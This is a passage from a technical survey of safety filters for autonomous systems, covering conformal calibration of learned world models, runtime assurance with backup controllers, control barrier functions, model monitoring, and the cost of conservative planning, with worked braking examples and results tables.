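To choose ε, the researchers use *conformal prediction*, which turns past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose nine recordings that the networks have not trained on have these disagreement scores, in order:

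0.21, 0.24, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.37, 0.45, 0.90

If a tenth recording is exchangeable with the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The new score therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being no higher than the eighth score, 0.45. In general, for N recordings and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. A 90 per cent guarantee needs the ninth score, 0.90. A 95 per cent guarantee would need a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the engineers would have to collect at least 19 recordings in total.

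The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the networks. Successive frames of a recording are not exchangeable, so Seo and colleagues score each recording as a whole, using a high percentile of the disagreement within it.

The calibration recordings are all familiar, so the guarantee limits only how often the filter mistakes a familiar recording for an unfamiliar one. It does not limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar situation, which is the error that causes accidents. Calibrating that rate would require a representative sample of unfamiliar situations.

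### From a simulated car to a Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car, using recordings that never showed the forbidden region. They could compute the correct answer for every state, and UNISafe correctly identified 93 per cent of the safe states and 95 per cent of the unsafe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it identified only 43 per cent of the unsafe states. A method that measured familiarity from the latent state alone, without the action, identified 56 per cent of them. This fits the example of the vanishing car, which reappears in a state that looks familiar.

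In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results are percentages of attempts from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| LatentSafe (known failures only) | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 |
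| UNISafe with total variance instead of disagreement | 54 | 18 | 28 |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and slightly raised the success rate. The version in the last row failed a little less often, but it also reacted to ordinary randomness and left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. One attempt in five still failed with UNISafe, so a calibrated threshold doesn't guarantee safety.

The third task used a real arm and a Jenga tower. The researchers trained the model on 720 recordings. Only 90 showed failures, and a tower can fall in far more than 90 ways. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and fewer ended in failure with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. Seo and colleagues state that their statistical assurance covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the whole filter.

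### Predicting the chance of staying safe

Another approach estimates the probability that a system will be safe at a later time. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, built such predictors for a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car with a camera. Some predict safety directly from recent images. Others first forecast future latent states, which a second network then classifies as safe or unsafe.

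Every predictor for the racing car got worse when predicting further ahead. The simplest direct predictor wrongly classified 27 per cent of unsafe cases as safe at 60 steps ahead and 54 per cent at 180. For the best forecasting version, the figure rose from 18 to 36 per cent.

Mao and colleagues therefore prefer a probability to a yes-or-no answer. A neural network's raw score is usually a poor estimate of probability, so they use separate data to adjust the scores to match observed frequencies. For the cart at 30 steps, this reduced the average gap between predicted and observed safety from 0.74 to 0.006 for the simplest predictor. For one of the physical car's predictors, the gap at 90 steps fell only from 0.33 to 0.21.

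The last step uses conformal prediction to calculate an upper bound on the remaining error. The program groups predictions with similar scores, repeatedly draws samples from each group, and measures the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the share that was actually safe. From these gaps it calculates a bound that should hold for 95 per cent of new samples. In tests, the bounds held for 96 to 98.5 per cent and averaged 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the cart and 0.06 for the physical car.

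A prediction of 0.90 with a limit of 0.09 therefore means that in a group of similar predictions, between 81 and 99 per cent of cases should turn out safe. This range does not apply to each individual case. A group of 60 cars could contain 50 that are certain to stay on the track and 10 on a bend with a 40 per cent chance of staying on, which also averages 0.90. A controller could not use that average to identify the ten cars it needs to slow down. The formal definition also covers only a single future step, so a car that leaves the track and returns before that step counts as safe.

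The guarantee applies to samples from the same validation data, and the components behind it can fail badly on different images. On ordinary images of the racing track, the network that classifies safety labelled 0.4 per cent of unsafe cases as safe. On 500 forecast images that looked unlike its training data, the figure was 53 per cent. Mao and colleagues reduced this to 7 per cent by adjusting the network during use so that its outputs were consistent across altered copies of each image. With the cart, the same technique only reduced the figure from 22 to 17 per cent.

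Mao and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar trajectory will naturally produce a wider interval. But the program fixes each group's limit in advance. If the network is confidently wrong about a strange image, the prediction goes into a high-scoring group and gets that group's usual limit.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

UNISafe has a similar weakness, because networks that learn from the same recordings can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested it on a simulated car crossing a slippery patch, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in any training recording. The networks made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

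Disagreement can also fade during a rollout. When Berger and colleagues started rollouts in unfamiliar states, disagreement among five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the position errors kept growing. UNISafe is partly protected against this because V keeps the lowest margin along the whole path. One transition above the threshold marks the path as unsafe, even if everything after it looks familiar. The protection fails if no transition crosses the threshold, as on the slippery patch.

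In another of Cao and Bansal's tests, UNISafe was too cautious. A simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the methods they tried, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. How strongly disagreement indicates error depends on the task.

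A calibrated threshold can hide a dangerous weakness even when conditions stay the same. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each of their safety checks to accept at most 2 per cent of unsafe actions. The check that could not detect the block accepted 1.8 per cent overall, but 15 per cent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Its overall rate was low because walls caused most of the danger and it handled them well. To meet the limit, this check also rejected 30 per cent of safe actions, compared with 16 per cent for the check with the separate encoder.

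Using a filter can itself cause a distribution shift. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left extending the guarantee to the actions a planner proposes for future work. A planner tends to propose actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

### Sets around a learned prediction

In some work from 2026, learned models predict a set of possible states instead of a single one. Cao and Bansal measure the model's error directly, as the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next image. They draw a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and use the lowest V in the ball. On the slippery patch, the errors rose at once, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

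In another experiment, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs replayed 60 successful and 60 failed attempts with each of four methods. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new method rescued at least twice as many failed attempts as any of the others.

The ball does not contain every plausible state, however. The method aims for the true latent state to fall outside it in one step out of five. Each miss changes the setting towards a larger ball by four times as much as each hit changes it back. An upper limit on the radius, which the researchers calibrate on earlier recordings, allows further misses. With the settings for the real arm, the theorem gives a 75 per cent probability that the share of misses in T steps is at most

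0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T

For a ten-second run of 150 steps, that is 56 per cent. The experimental results are much more encouraging than this guarantee. Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and provides no formal guarantee of safety. The method also depends on the encoder. If the encoder discards an obstacle, the obstacle will be missing from both the prediction and the observation, so comparing them may show no discrepancy.

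*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the reachability methods for known systems. It uses conformal prediction to fit an ellipsoid around the model's one-step error, and the ellipsoid's shape depends on the state and action. The planner propagates these ellipsoids along a planned path and requires the whole tube they form to stay among latent states that a classifier labels safe and that resemble the training data. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that respected each constraint.

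| Constraint | Planner with tubes | Same planner without tubes | Latent reachability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an arm's joint within a range | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep the gripper below 9 cm while carrying a cube | 94 | 31 | 0 |
| Move a rope around an obstacle | 100 | 69 | 37 |

The middle column gives the most informative comparison, since both planners use the same learned model and classifier. Allowing for the model's error improved safety in the two harder tasks, and the planner with tubes still completed 97 and 89 per cent of those runs. But it had only 35 runs per task, and even 35 safe runs out of 35 show only that the failure rate is below about 8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

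Under the accompanying theorem, the latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan with a chosen probability. The method divides the permitted error among the steps. A 10 per cent chance of leaving the tube over 20 steps allows 0.5 per cent per step, which takes at least 199 held-out transitions to calibrate. The classifier's own error rate adds to this risk. The theorem also assumes that errors during planned motion are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues try to make this assumption realistic by collecting data from varied starting positions and goals, but it can still fail if the planner finds actions that the data barely covers.

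Physical limits would help here, but they are hard to apply because a latent variable may not correspond to speed, distance or any other quantity with a known maximum. Mao and colleagues list physical constraints on latent states as future work.

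## Keeping a controller inside its operating envelope

A set-valued model can keep a machine safe even if nobody has verified its controller. A checker between the controller and the machine allows an action only if a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards, whatever disturbance in W occurs. Hobbs and colleagues call this *run time assurance*.

The unverified controller may be a neural network, a language model or a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That system predicts a single recovery path and adds a buffer. Engineers can use a set-valued model to calculate how large the buffer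 has to be.

### The checking loop

The loop has four parts, which repeat at every time step:

1. The controller proposes an action.
2. The checker computes every state that the action could lead to under some disturbance in W.
3. From all those states, it computes where the system could go if the backup controller took over for the next N steps.
4. If these sets avoid the unsafe region and the last one lies inside a safe final set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

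The system must not be able to leave the final set while the backup is in control. For a car, this set could be all the states in which it is standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second and is 38 metres away. The backup controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but slopes, wind and worn brakes can raise or lower that deceleration by up to 2. In the worst case the car slows at only 6, so from speed v it needs v²/12 metres to stop.

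The controller proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. At worst, the car will then be moving at 20.5 metres per second with 35.98 metres left. It would need 35.02 metres to stop, so the checker allows the action. If the worst case happens and the controller proposes the same action again, the car could reach 21 metres per second with 33.9 metres left, but it would need 36.75 metres to stop. The checker therefore rejects the action, and the backup applies the brakes.

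Stopping from 20.5 metres per second can take 3.4 seconds, so a checker that looks only three seconds ahead could not confirm the stop. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives the general rule that when the backup is braking, the look-ahead must be longer than the stopping time.

### Why the loop keeps the system safe

A state is *recoverable* if, for every sequence of disturbances from W, the backup controller starting there avoids the unsafe region for N steps and ends in the final set. The proof shows by induction that the system is in a recoverable state at every step.

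The system must start in a recoverable state. Suppose the state at step k is recoverable. If the checker approves the controller's action, it has confirmed that every possible next state is recoverable. If the checker rejects the action, the backup takes one step of its plan. The remaining N − 1 steps are safe and end in the final set, where the backup can hold the system for one more step. The next state therefore also has N safe steps ahead of it, which makes it recoverable. Either way, the state at step k + 1 is recoverable and therefore safe.

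The proof doesn't depend on the controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof. They still need a sound model, an accurate reading of the current state, and a checker that finishes in time.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of requiring engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller works. If the backup produces a bad plan, the system can keep following the last plan that passed the checks. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

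### Switching between two controllers

The loop above is a version of the *simplex architecture*, in which a switch gives control to either the unverified controller or the backup. Versions differ mainly in how they determine whether a state is recoverable.

An explicit method computes the recoverable region in advance, so the checker only has to test whether a state lies inside it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut that shrinks the region by the maximum distance the state can move in one time step. The system switches to the backup when the current state leaves the smaller region. The test is very fast if a polynomial describes the boundary. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) notes that evaluating a polynomial takes much less computation than finding a reachable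 set at every decision.

Computing the region in advance is often impossible for complex systems. An implicit method instead predicts what would happen from the current state, as in the four-part loop, which also makes it easier to account for a new obstacle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes a vehicle's reachable set as it drives, and switches to the safety controller if the set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

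But errors grow with the length of the prediction. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, calculate one nominal path under the backup controller and surround it with a widening tube. If disturbances are no larger than ξ, the real path after time τ is at most this far from the nominal one:

δ(τ) = (ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

The constant L limits how quickly two nearby paths can separate. With ξ = 0.1 and L = 1, the tube's radius is 0.17 after one second, 1.9 after three and 14.7 after five. The backup reaches a larger final set sooner, which can greatly reduce the margin needed. The radius levels off if the backup controller pulls nearby paths together. Van Wijk and colleagues use a bound of this kind for a rotating spacecraft.

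Designers must also decide when the backup should return control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional simplex architecture, a backup that takes over stays in control forever. They add a way to switch back and retrain the neural controller after it proposes something unsafe. A system that switches back too readily can flip rapidly between controllers, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out its actuators. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

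### A barrier condition with the worst disturbance

*Control barrier functions* allow a more gradual intervention than a switch. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge, and a filter limits how fast h may fall. Suppose the state x changes at the rate

dx/dt = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w

Here f(x) is the system's motion without any action or disturbance, and the other two terms give the effects of the action u and the disturbance w. Hobbs and colleagues define a *robust* control barrier function by the condition that, at every state in the envelope, some action satisfies

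∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g₁(x)u + ∇h·g₂(x)w + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every w in W

The first three terms use the gradient ∇h to give the rates at which the system's own motion, the action and the disturbance change h. The last term, α(h), is the fastest rate at which h may fall. It is zero at the edge of the envelope and larger further inside, so the state can approach the edge but never cross it. The inequality must hold for every disturbance w, so the worst one determines which actions are allowed.

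The filter then picks the allowed action closest to the one the controller proposed, which a computer can do quickly. If W is a box or another shape with flat sides, the filter only has to check the corners of W.

For the car, let d be the distance to the wall, b the hardest braking available and ω the largest disturbance. A suitable barrier function is

h = 2(b − ω)d − v²

This is zero when the car needs the whole remaining distance to stop. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition simplifies to

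u ≤ −b + h/2v

At the edge, the car must brake as hard as it can. With b = 8 and ω = 2, a car travelling at 20 metres per second may not accelerate once it is within 60 metres of the wall, and must then brake progressively. With a simplex switch, it could hold its speed until about 36 metres away and would then brake at full force.

The final formula contains ω only through h. If the designer had left ω out and used h = 2bd − v², the condition at the edge would require braking at b + ω, which is harder than the car can brake. So besides putting the worst disturbance into the inequality, the designer must make the envelope small enough that some available action always satisfies the inequality.

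### What changes the size of the envelope

The table gives the distance the car needs at 20 metres per second, using the formula v²/2(b − ω). Braking and disturbances are in metres per second squared.

| Backup's braking | No disturbance | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 m | 67 m | 100 m | 200 m |
| 6 | 33 m | 40 m | 50 m | 67 m |
| 8 | 25 m | 29 m | 33 m | 40 m |

A larger disturbance set shrinks the envelope, and a better backup controller widens it. With disturbances of up to 2, replacing the weakest backup with the strongest reduces the required distance from 100 metres to 33. The assumed limit on disturbances also matters less with a stronger backup. Raising it from 0 to 3 adds 150 metres for the weakest backup but only 15 for the strongest. No distance is enough if disturbances can be as large as the braking.

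Giving the backup more manoeuvres also widens the envelope, since a state is recoverable if any one of them works. The F-16's ground-avoidance system has a single manoeuvre, but a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. Such a system can wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then carry it out. But a single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify, and Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the F-16 system partly because its manoeuvre was familiar from their training.

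### A language model that proposes driving decisions

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies this kind of checking to a large language model. Its system, SanDRA, describes the traffic scene in words, including the lanes, the weather and the speeds of nearby vehicles. The language model then suggests three decisions, ranked from best to worst. Each combines a speed action, such as slowing down, with a lane action, such as moving left.

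A program translates each decision into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. "Stop", for example, means that the car must come to a standstill within the planning horizon and stay there. The checker computes where the car could go while following the decision and removes every state in which it might collide. It can also remove states that break German traffic rules. A decision passes if some states remain at every time step. The car follows the first decision that passes. If none passes, or the language model takes too long, the car follows a fail-safe plan.

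The reachable set serves a different purpose here than in the four-part loop, because the checker searches for at least one safe path. SanDRA over-approximates this set, so if it is empty, the decision is certainly unsafe, but a non-empty set may still contain no path the car can drive. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the fail-safe plan, which the system prepares in parallel.

In one simulated scene, a car approached a junction with the instruction to "drive faster". GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. This failed because, after 2.4 seconds, the predicted position of the vehicle ahead ruled out every remaining state. The second suggestion also failed, but the third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed. When the researchers added the traffic rules, the third suggestion failed too, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without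 braking abruptly. The car therefore followed the fail-safe plan and stopped.

The main test used a motorway simulator with three traffic settings. Lin and colleagues ran each of ten starting situations three times in every setting, and compared SanDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver that has a memory of past experience but no formal check. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision, and how often the car used its fail-safe action in the second setting.

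| System | Four lanes | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Fail-safe steps, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93 | 53 | 77 | – |
| SanDRA, most likely trajectories | 83 | 73 | 83 | 7% |
| SanDRA, most likely trajectories and traffic rules | 100 | 97 | 100 | 25% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27% |

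The second and fourth rows show the benefit of sets most clearly. In the denser four-lane traffic, replacing the most likely trajectories with sets raised the success rate from 73 to 100 per cent, with almost no change in fail-safe braking. The comparison is imperfect because the checker looked three seconds ahead with the most likely trajectories and 1.6 seconds ahead with sets.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence for the guarantee itself. The other cars followed a standard driving model rather than the worst behaviour the sets allow. In most runs, the car also started closer to the one ahead than the safe-distance rule permits, but the induction proof requires a start from which it can recover. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so a harder-braking version of its "slower" command served as the fail-safe action.

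SanDRA needs the language model for its preferences among possible decisions, but not for safety. On average, GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer and the safety check took 0.03 seconds. Even checking all twelve decisions took less time than GPT-4o's answer.

### When the model stops holding

The proof fails if the real system leaves the model's sets, and the loop by itself doesn't detect this.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide a world model into a domain model, which describes how things move, and a local model, which records what is currently around the system. They warn that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". A guard that keeps a drone inside a permitted block of airspace can build its local model with conventional navigation equipment, which engineers know how to verify, but a self-driving car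 usually needs machine learning to detect pedestrians.

The simplest monitor compares each new measurement with the predicted set. Suppose the car is at the edge of its envelope, 33.3 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, when the backup starts braking. After a tenth of a second, the speed should be between 19.0 and 19.4 metres per second. The sensor reads 19.55, so the car is slowing at only 4.5 metres per second squared, and the disturbance is 3.5, above the assumed maximum of 2. The monitor detects the error almost immediately, but the car will still hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

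Measurements inside the set don't show that the model would hold in an emergency. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend also tracking lesser claims that support the main one, such as the claim that a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians. Repeated violations can reveal a dirty sensor before anybody is hurt.

Some systems can return to the envelope after leaving it. In tests of aircraft control, *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) found that a standard barrier filter failed to keep the aircraft within its limits when there were disturbances or model errors. An added recovery law brought the aircraft back after a brief violation. Recovery helps only when the aircraft can briefly exceed a limit safely, which is impossible if the limit is the ground.

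Another option is to estimate the disturbance during operation and adjust the set around the estimate. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) proves a bound on the error of such an estimate, but the proof assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance can change, and a sudden brake failure could exceed that limit.

The backup controller depends on assumptions too. If a navigation reading is wrong, the F-16 system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore does not start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed, which leaves the pilot without protection.

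### Combining several monitors

A safety proof usually depends on several assumptions, each of which needs its own monitor. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) developed an early method for combining the monitors' estimates. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions, written as a logical formula such as "A and B". For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, and adjust the estimates to match observed frequencies. Finally, they combine the estimates according to the formula.

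If A has a probability of 0.9 and B of 0.8, and the two are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.72. Without independence, it could be anything from 0.7 to 0.8, so the assumption matters little here. It matters more for redundant sensors, where the formula is "A or B". The chance that both sensors fail is 2 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if B works only when A does.

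Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car that had to climb a hill in time and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. The underwater vehicle had a jammed fin in about a third of its runs. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a position and heading that the proof covered, and the other estimated whether its recent movements fitted the model. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen safe case above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would give 0.5.

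| Score | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors helped, but only slightly for the underwater vehicle. The product could also be overconfident, exceeding the actual rate of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in the worst band of scores for both systems. More cautious calibration fixed this for the underwater vehicle but not for the car. The researchers suggest using such scores as an early warning, not as the final test of safety.

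Recent work relies more on formal statistical tests. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests whether a system's observed trajectories still fit its barrier function. "Anytime-valid" means that the test's error rate holds however often somebody looks at the results. An alarm triggers an intervention, and the new data can then be used to update both the barrier and the controller. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses observed losses to certify a margin c for model error in the condition

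h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state)

If h is now 10 and γ is 0.1, the model must predict a next value of at least 9 + c. Statistical tests of this kind need enough observations to distinguish a wrong model from bad luck, so they are better suited to brakes that wear out over months than to a patch of ice, which a car may cross in less than a second.

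## What conservatism costs and how it can be reduced

A larger disturbance set protects against more surprises, but the controller then has to allow for them on every trip, including the many on which none happens. The 111-metre gap on the motorway is one example. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports another, from a simulated motorway on which a driver cuts in. A planner that relied on a single prediction averaged 19.86 metres per second, while one that allowed for worst-case accelerations by the other cars averaged 15.75, which adds about two minutes over ten kilometres. However, the faster planner crashed in 27 per cent of its runs, while the slower one never crashed.

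The slower, worst-case planner also gave a rougher ride. Its peak sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt) was more than twice the other planner's, because it braked and swerved to avoid places the other car could have reached but didn't.

Conservatism can have worse effects than a slow and bumpy ride. The planner may find no acceptable plan, or a cautious plan may cause an accident.

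### The freezing robot

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how the planners of many mobile robots classify every path forward as unsafe once a crowded scene is complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

In the earlier pedestrian model, free space runs out quickly. After two seconds, the disc for a person initially standing still has a radius of 1.55 metres, including the body, and an area of about 7.5 square metres. In a crowd with one person per square metre, the combined area of the discs is about 7.5 times the area of the floor.

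Better predictions help only up to a point. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. Suppose the known paths of n people are z₁ to zₙ. The planner looks for the robot path r with the lowest cost

c(r, z₁, z₂, …, zₙ)

where the cost grows with the length of the path and with any collisions. Each additional person takes up more of the same floor, so the lowest available cost can only rise, and in a dense enough crowd there is no free path left. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading each person over a larger area. Even in a sparse crowd, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot to go all the way around them, although they would have let it through.

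People get through crowds by making room for each other, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed doesn't account for this. In one of Trautman's runs in a university dining hall, the robot hit a wall while trying to avoid everyone.

Trautman's solution is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

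1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 where two paths meet and about 0.99 where they are 3h apart. So in the most probable combinations of paths, everyone shifts a little. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination.

Trautman collected data on 488 runs in the dining hall at busy times. At close to one person per square metre, the best version of the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Expecting people to make room therefore made the robot safer as well as more efficient.

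But expecting people to make room is also an assumption about them, and somebody looking at a phone may not do it. Trautman answers that as the robot gets closer, its observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and it goes around the person. That is reasonable for a slow robot indoors, but a car travelling at 50 km/h may be too close to stop by the time it is clear that a pedestrian isn't giving way.

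### Braking that causes collisions

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated sudden braking by automated cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the cars contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles, saying the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

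Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes one trigger for the hard braking, a cyclist in or near a crosswalk just after the Zoox car's light turned green. NHTSA's recall notice (2025) gives another, a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind, which is one of the worst times to brake hard.

The recall undermines the assumption behind many backup controllers that braking is always safe. It doesn't show that set-valued models cause such crashes, since a single wrong prediction can also make a car brake for no reason.

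The harder the car brakes, the larger the gap a vehicle behind it needs to avoid a collision. Suppose a car and a motorcyclist are both travelling at 12 metres per second, and the rider takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The rider needs a gap of 12 metres if the car also brakes at 6, but only 3 metres if the car brakes at 3. Under a specification that covers only what the car might run into, the two manoeuvres count as equally safe. Under RSS, the rider would be at fault for following too closely, but assigning fault doesn't prevent the injury.

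### One euro in cash or a cheque for a thousand

Some of the loss from conservatism comes from the worst-case decision rule itself. LaValle's *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* gives an example in which a friend offers a choice between one euro in cash and a cheque for 1,000 euros that has a small chance of bouncing. Worst-case reasoning picks the cash because the cheque could turn out to be worth nothing. It does so even if the friend is rich and reliable, because the rule cannot use that information.

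LaValle adds that for almost any worst-case decision, some set of probabilities would lead to the same choice. In this example, the cash has the higher expected value only if the cheque bounces more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Somebody who takes the cash is acting as if they believed that, and can fairly be asked to justify it.

This argument is weaker against the controllers described so far, because most of them apply worst-case reasoning only to the safety specification. Ending up with nothing doesn't violate a specification, so such a controller could take the cheque. If the person needed one euro for the last bus home, it would take the cash, which no longer seems absurd.

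LaValle's sonar, which occasionally reports an infinite distance, is a harder case because the robot needs the reading to stay safe. If the set of possible readings includes the infinite ones, the sonar becomes useless, but a set small enough to be useful may leave out readings that can occur. A probabilistic model avoids this problem by giving the bad readings a tiny probability, so it can still learn from the good ones.

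Sometimes the designer can compromise by assuming that at most one of any three successive readings is bad. If good readings are accurate to within 5 centimetres and the robot is standing still, the middle value of three readings is then always within 5 centimetres of the true distance, however wrong the bad reading is. This makes the sonar useful again, but the guarantee now fails if the robot faces a heavy curtain that absorbs three echoes in a row.

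### What each remedy assumes

Engineers have several ways of reducing these costs, and only some of them depend on a new assumption about the world.

| Remedy | How it reduces the cost | New assumption about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter computation | Removes states that only the algorithm added | None |
| Frequent replanning | Replaces old predictions with smaller sets after each measurement | None |
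| Contingency planning | Requires a fallback, but not the main plan, to avoid the whole set | None |
| Traffic rules | Leave out behaviour that breaks them | People obey the rules, or break them early enough for the car to react |
| Expected cooperation | Leaves out people who don't make room | People notice the robot and adjust |
| Bounds learned online | Limit each road user to what they have done so far | Nobody suddenly does more |
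| Most likely intention | Leaves out the other intentions | The system has identified the right one |

Tighter computation removes slack from sources such as the wrapping effect, but it cannot make the set smaller than W allows. Tighter sets still help a planner that needs only one safe fallback. As Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) point out in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, the planner finds one more often and can therefore keep more of its efficient options.

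Replanning helps because uncertainty about a given moment shrinks as the moment gets closer. For the woman at the kerb, the disc for two seconds ahead has a radius of 1.2 metres. A second later, the car measures her position and speed again. If the measurement is accurate, the disc for that same moment has a radius of only 0.3 metres. The new disc lies inside the old one, so any plan that avoided the old disc is still safe.

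However, a planner benefits little from this if it must find a complete path around the large disc before it starts moving. It needs a way to start moving while the disc is still large.

### A likely plan and a fallback

In *contingency planning*, the planner computes two plans that begin in the same way. The main plan suits the likely course of events, while the fallback avoids the whole reachable set. The car carries out part of the shared beginning and then plans again. In the version by Yang and colleagues, the planner minimises

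(1 − p) × (cost of the main plan) + p × (cost of the fallback)

where the designer chooses p between 0 and 1. With a larger p, the car slows down earlier.

If the prediction behind the main plan is wrong, the car can still switch to the fallback. The error may therefore make the drive slower or less comfortable, but it doesn't invalidate the safety argument.

A longer shared beginning makes the plans more conservative. Yang and colleagues used five steps of 0.08 seconds in their main tests. When they increased this to 20 steps or more, the simulated car often slowed down until the other driver's intention was clear, because the same path had to suit both cases for at least 1.6 seconds. If the two plans were identical throughout, the benefit of having separate plans would disappear.

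This method suits hidden traffic because there is usually nobody behind the obstacle, but the car has to be ready in case there is. Nyberg and colleagues list three collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 in which a bus, truck or SUV blocked a Waymo robotaxi's view of another road user.

Their planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles over five seconds. It keeps a branch only if the branch avoids the predicted positions of visible traffic and full braking from its end would avoid every position that visible or hidden traffic could reach. It then picks the remaining branch with the lowest penalty for jerk and deviation from the target speed.

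In one simulation, a car drives over a crest on a single-lane road. Its target speed is 15 metres per second and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but near the top it can see only 15 metres ahead. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, it can stop within that distance only at 11.3 metres per second or less. At 15 metres per second, it would still be travelling at about 10 metres per second when it hit a stationary car that had been just out of sight.

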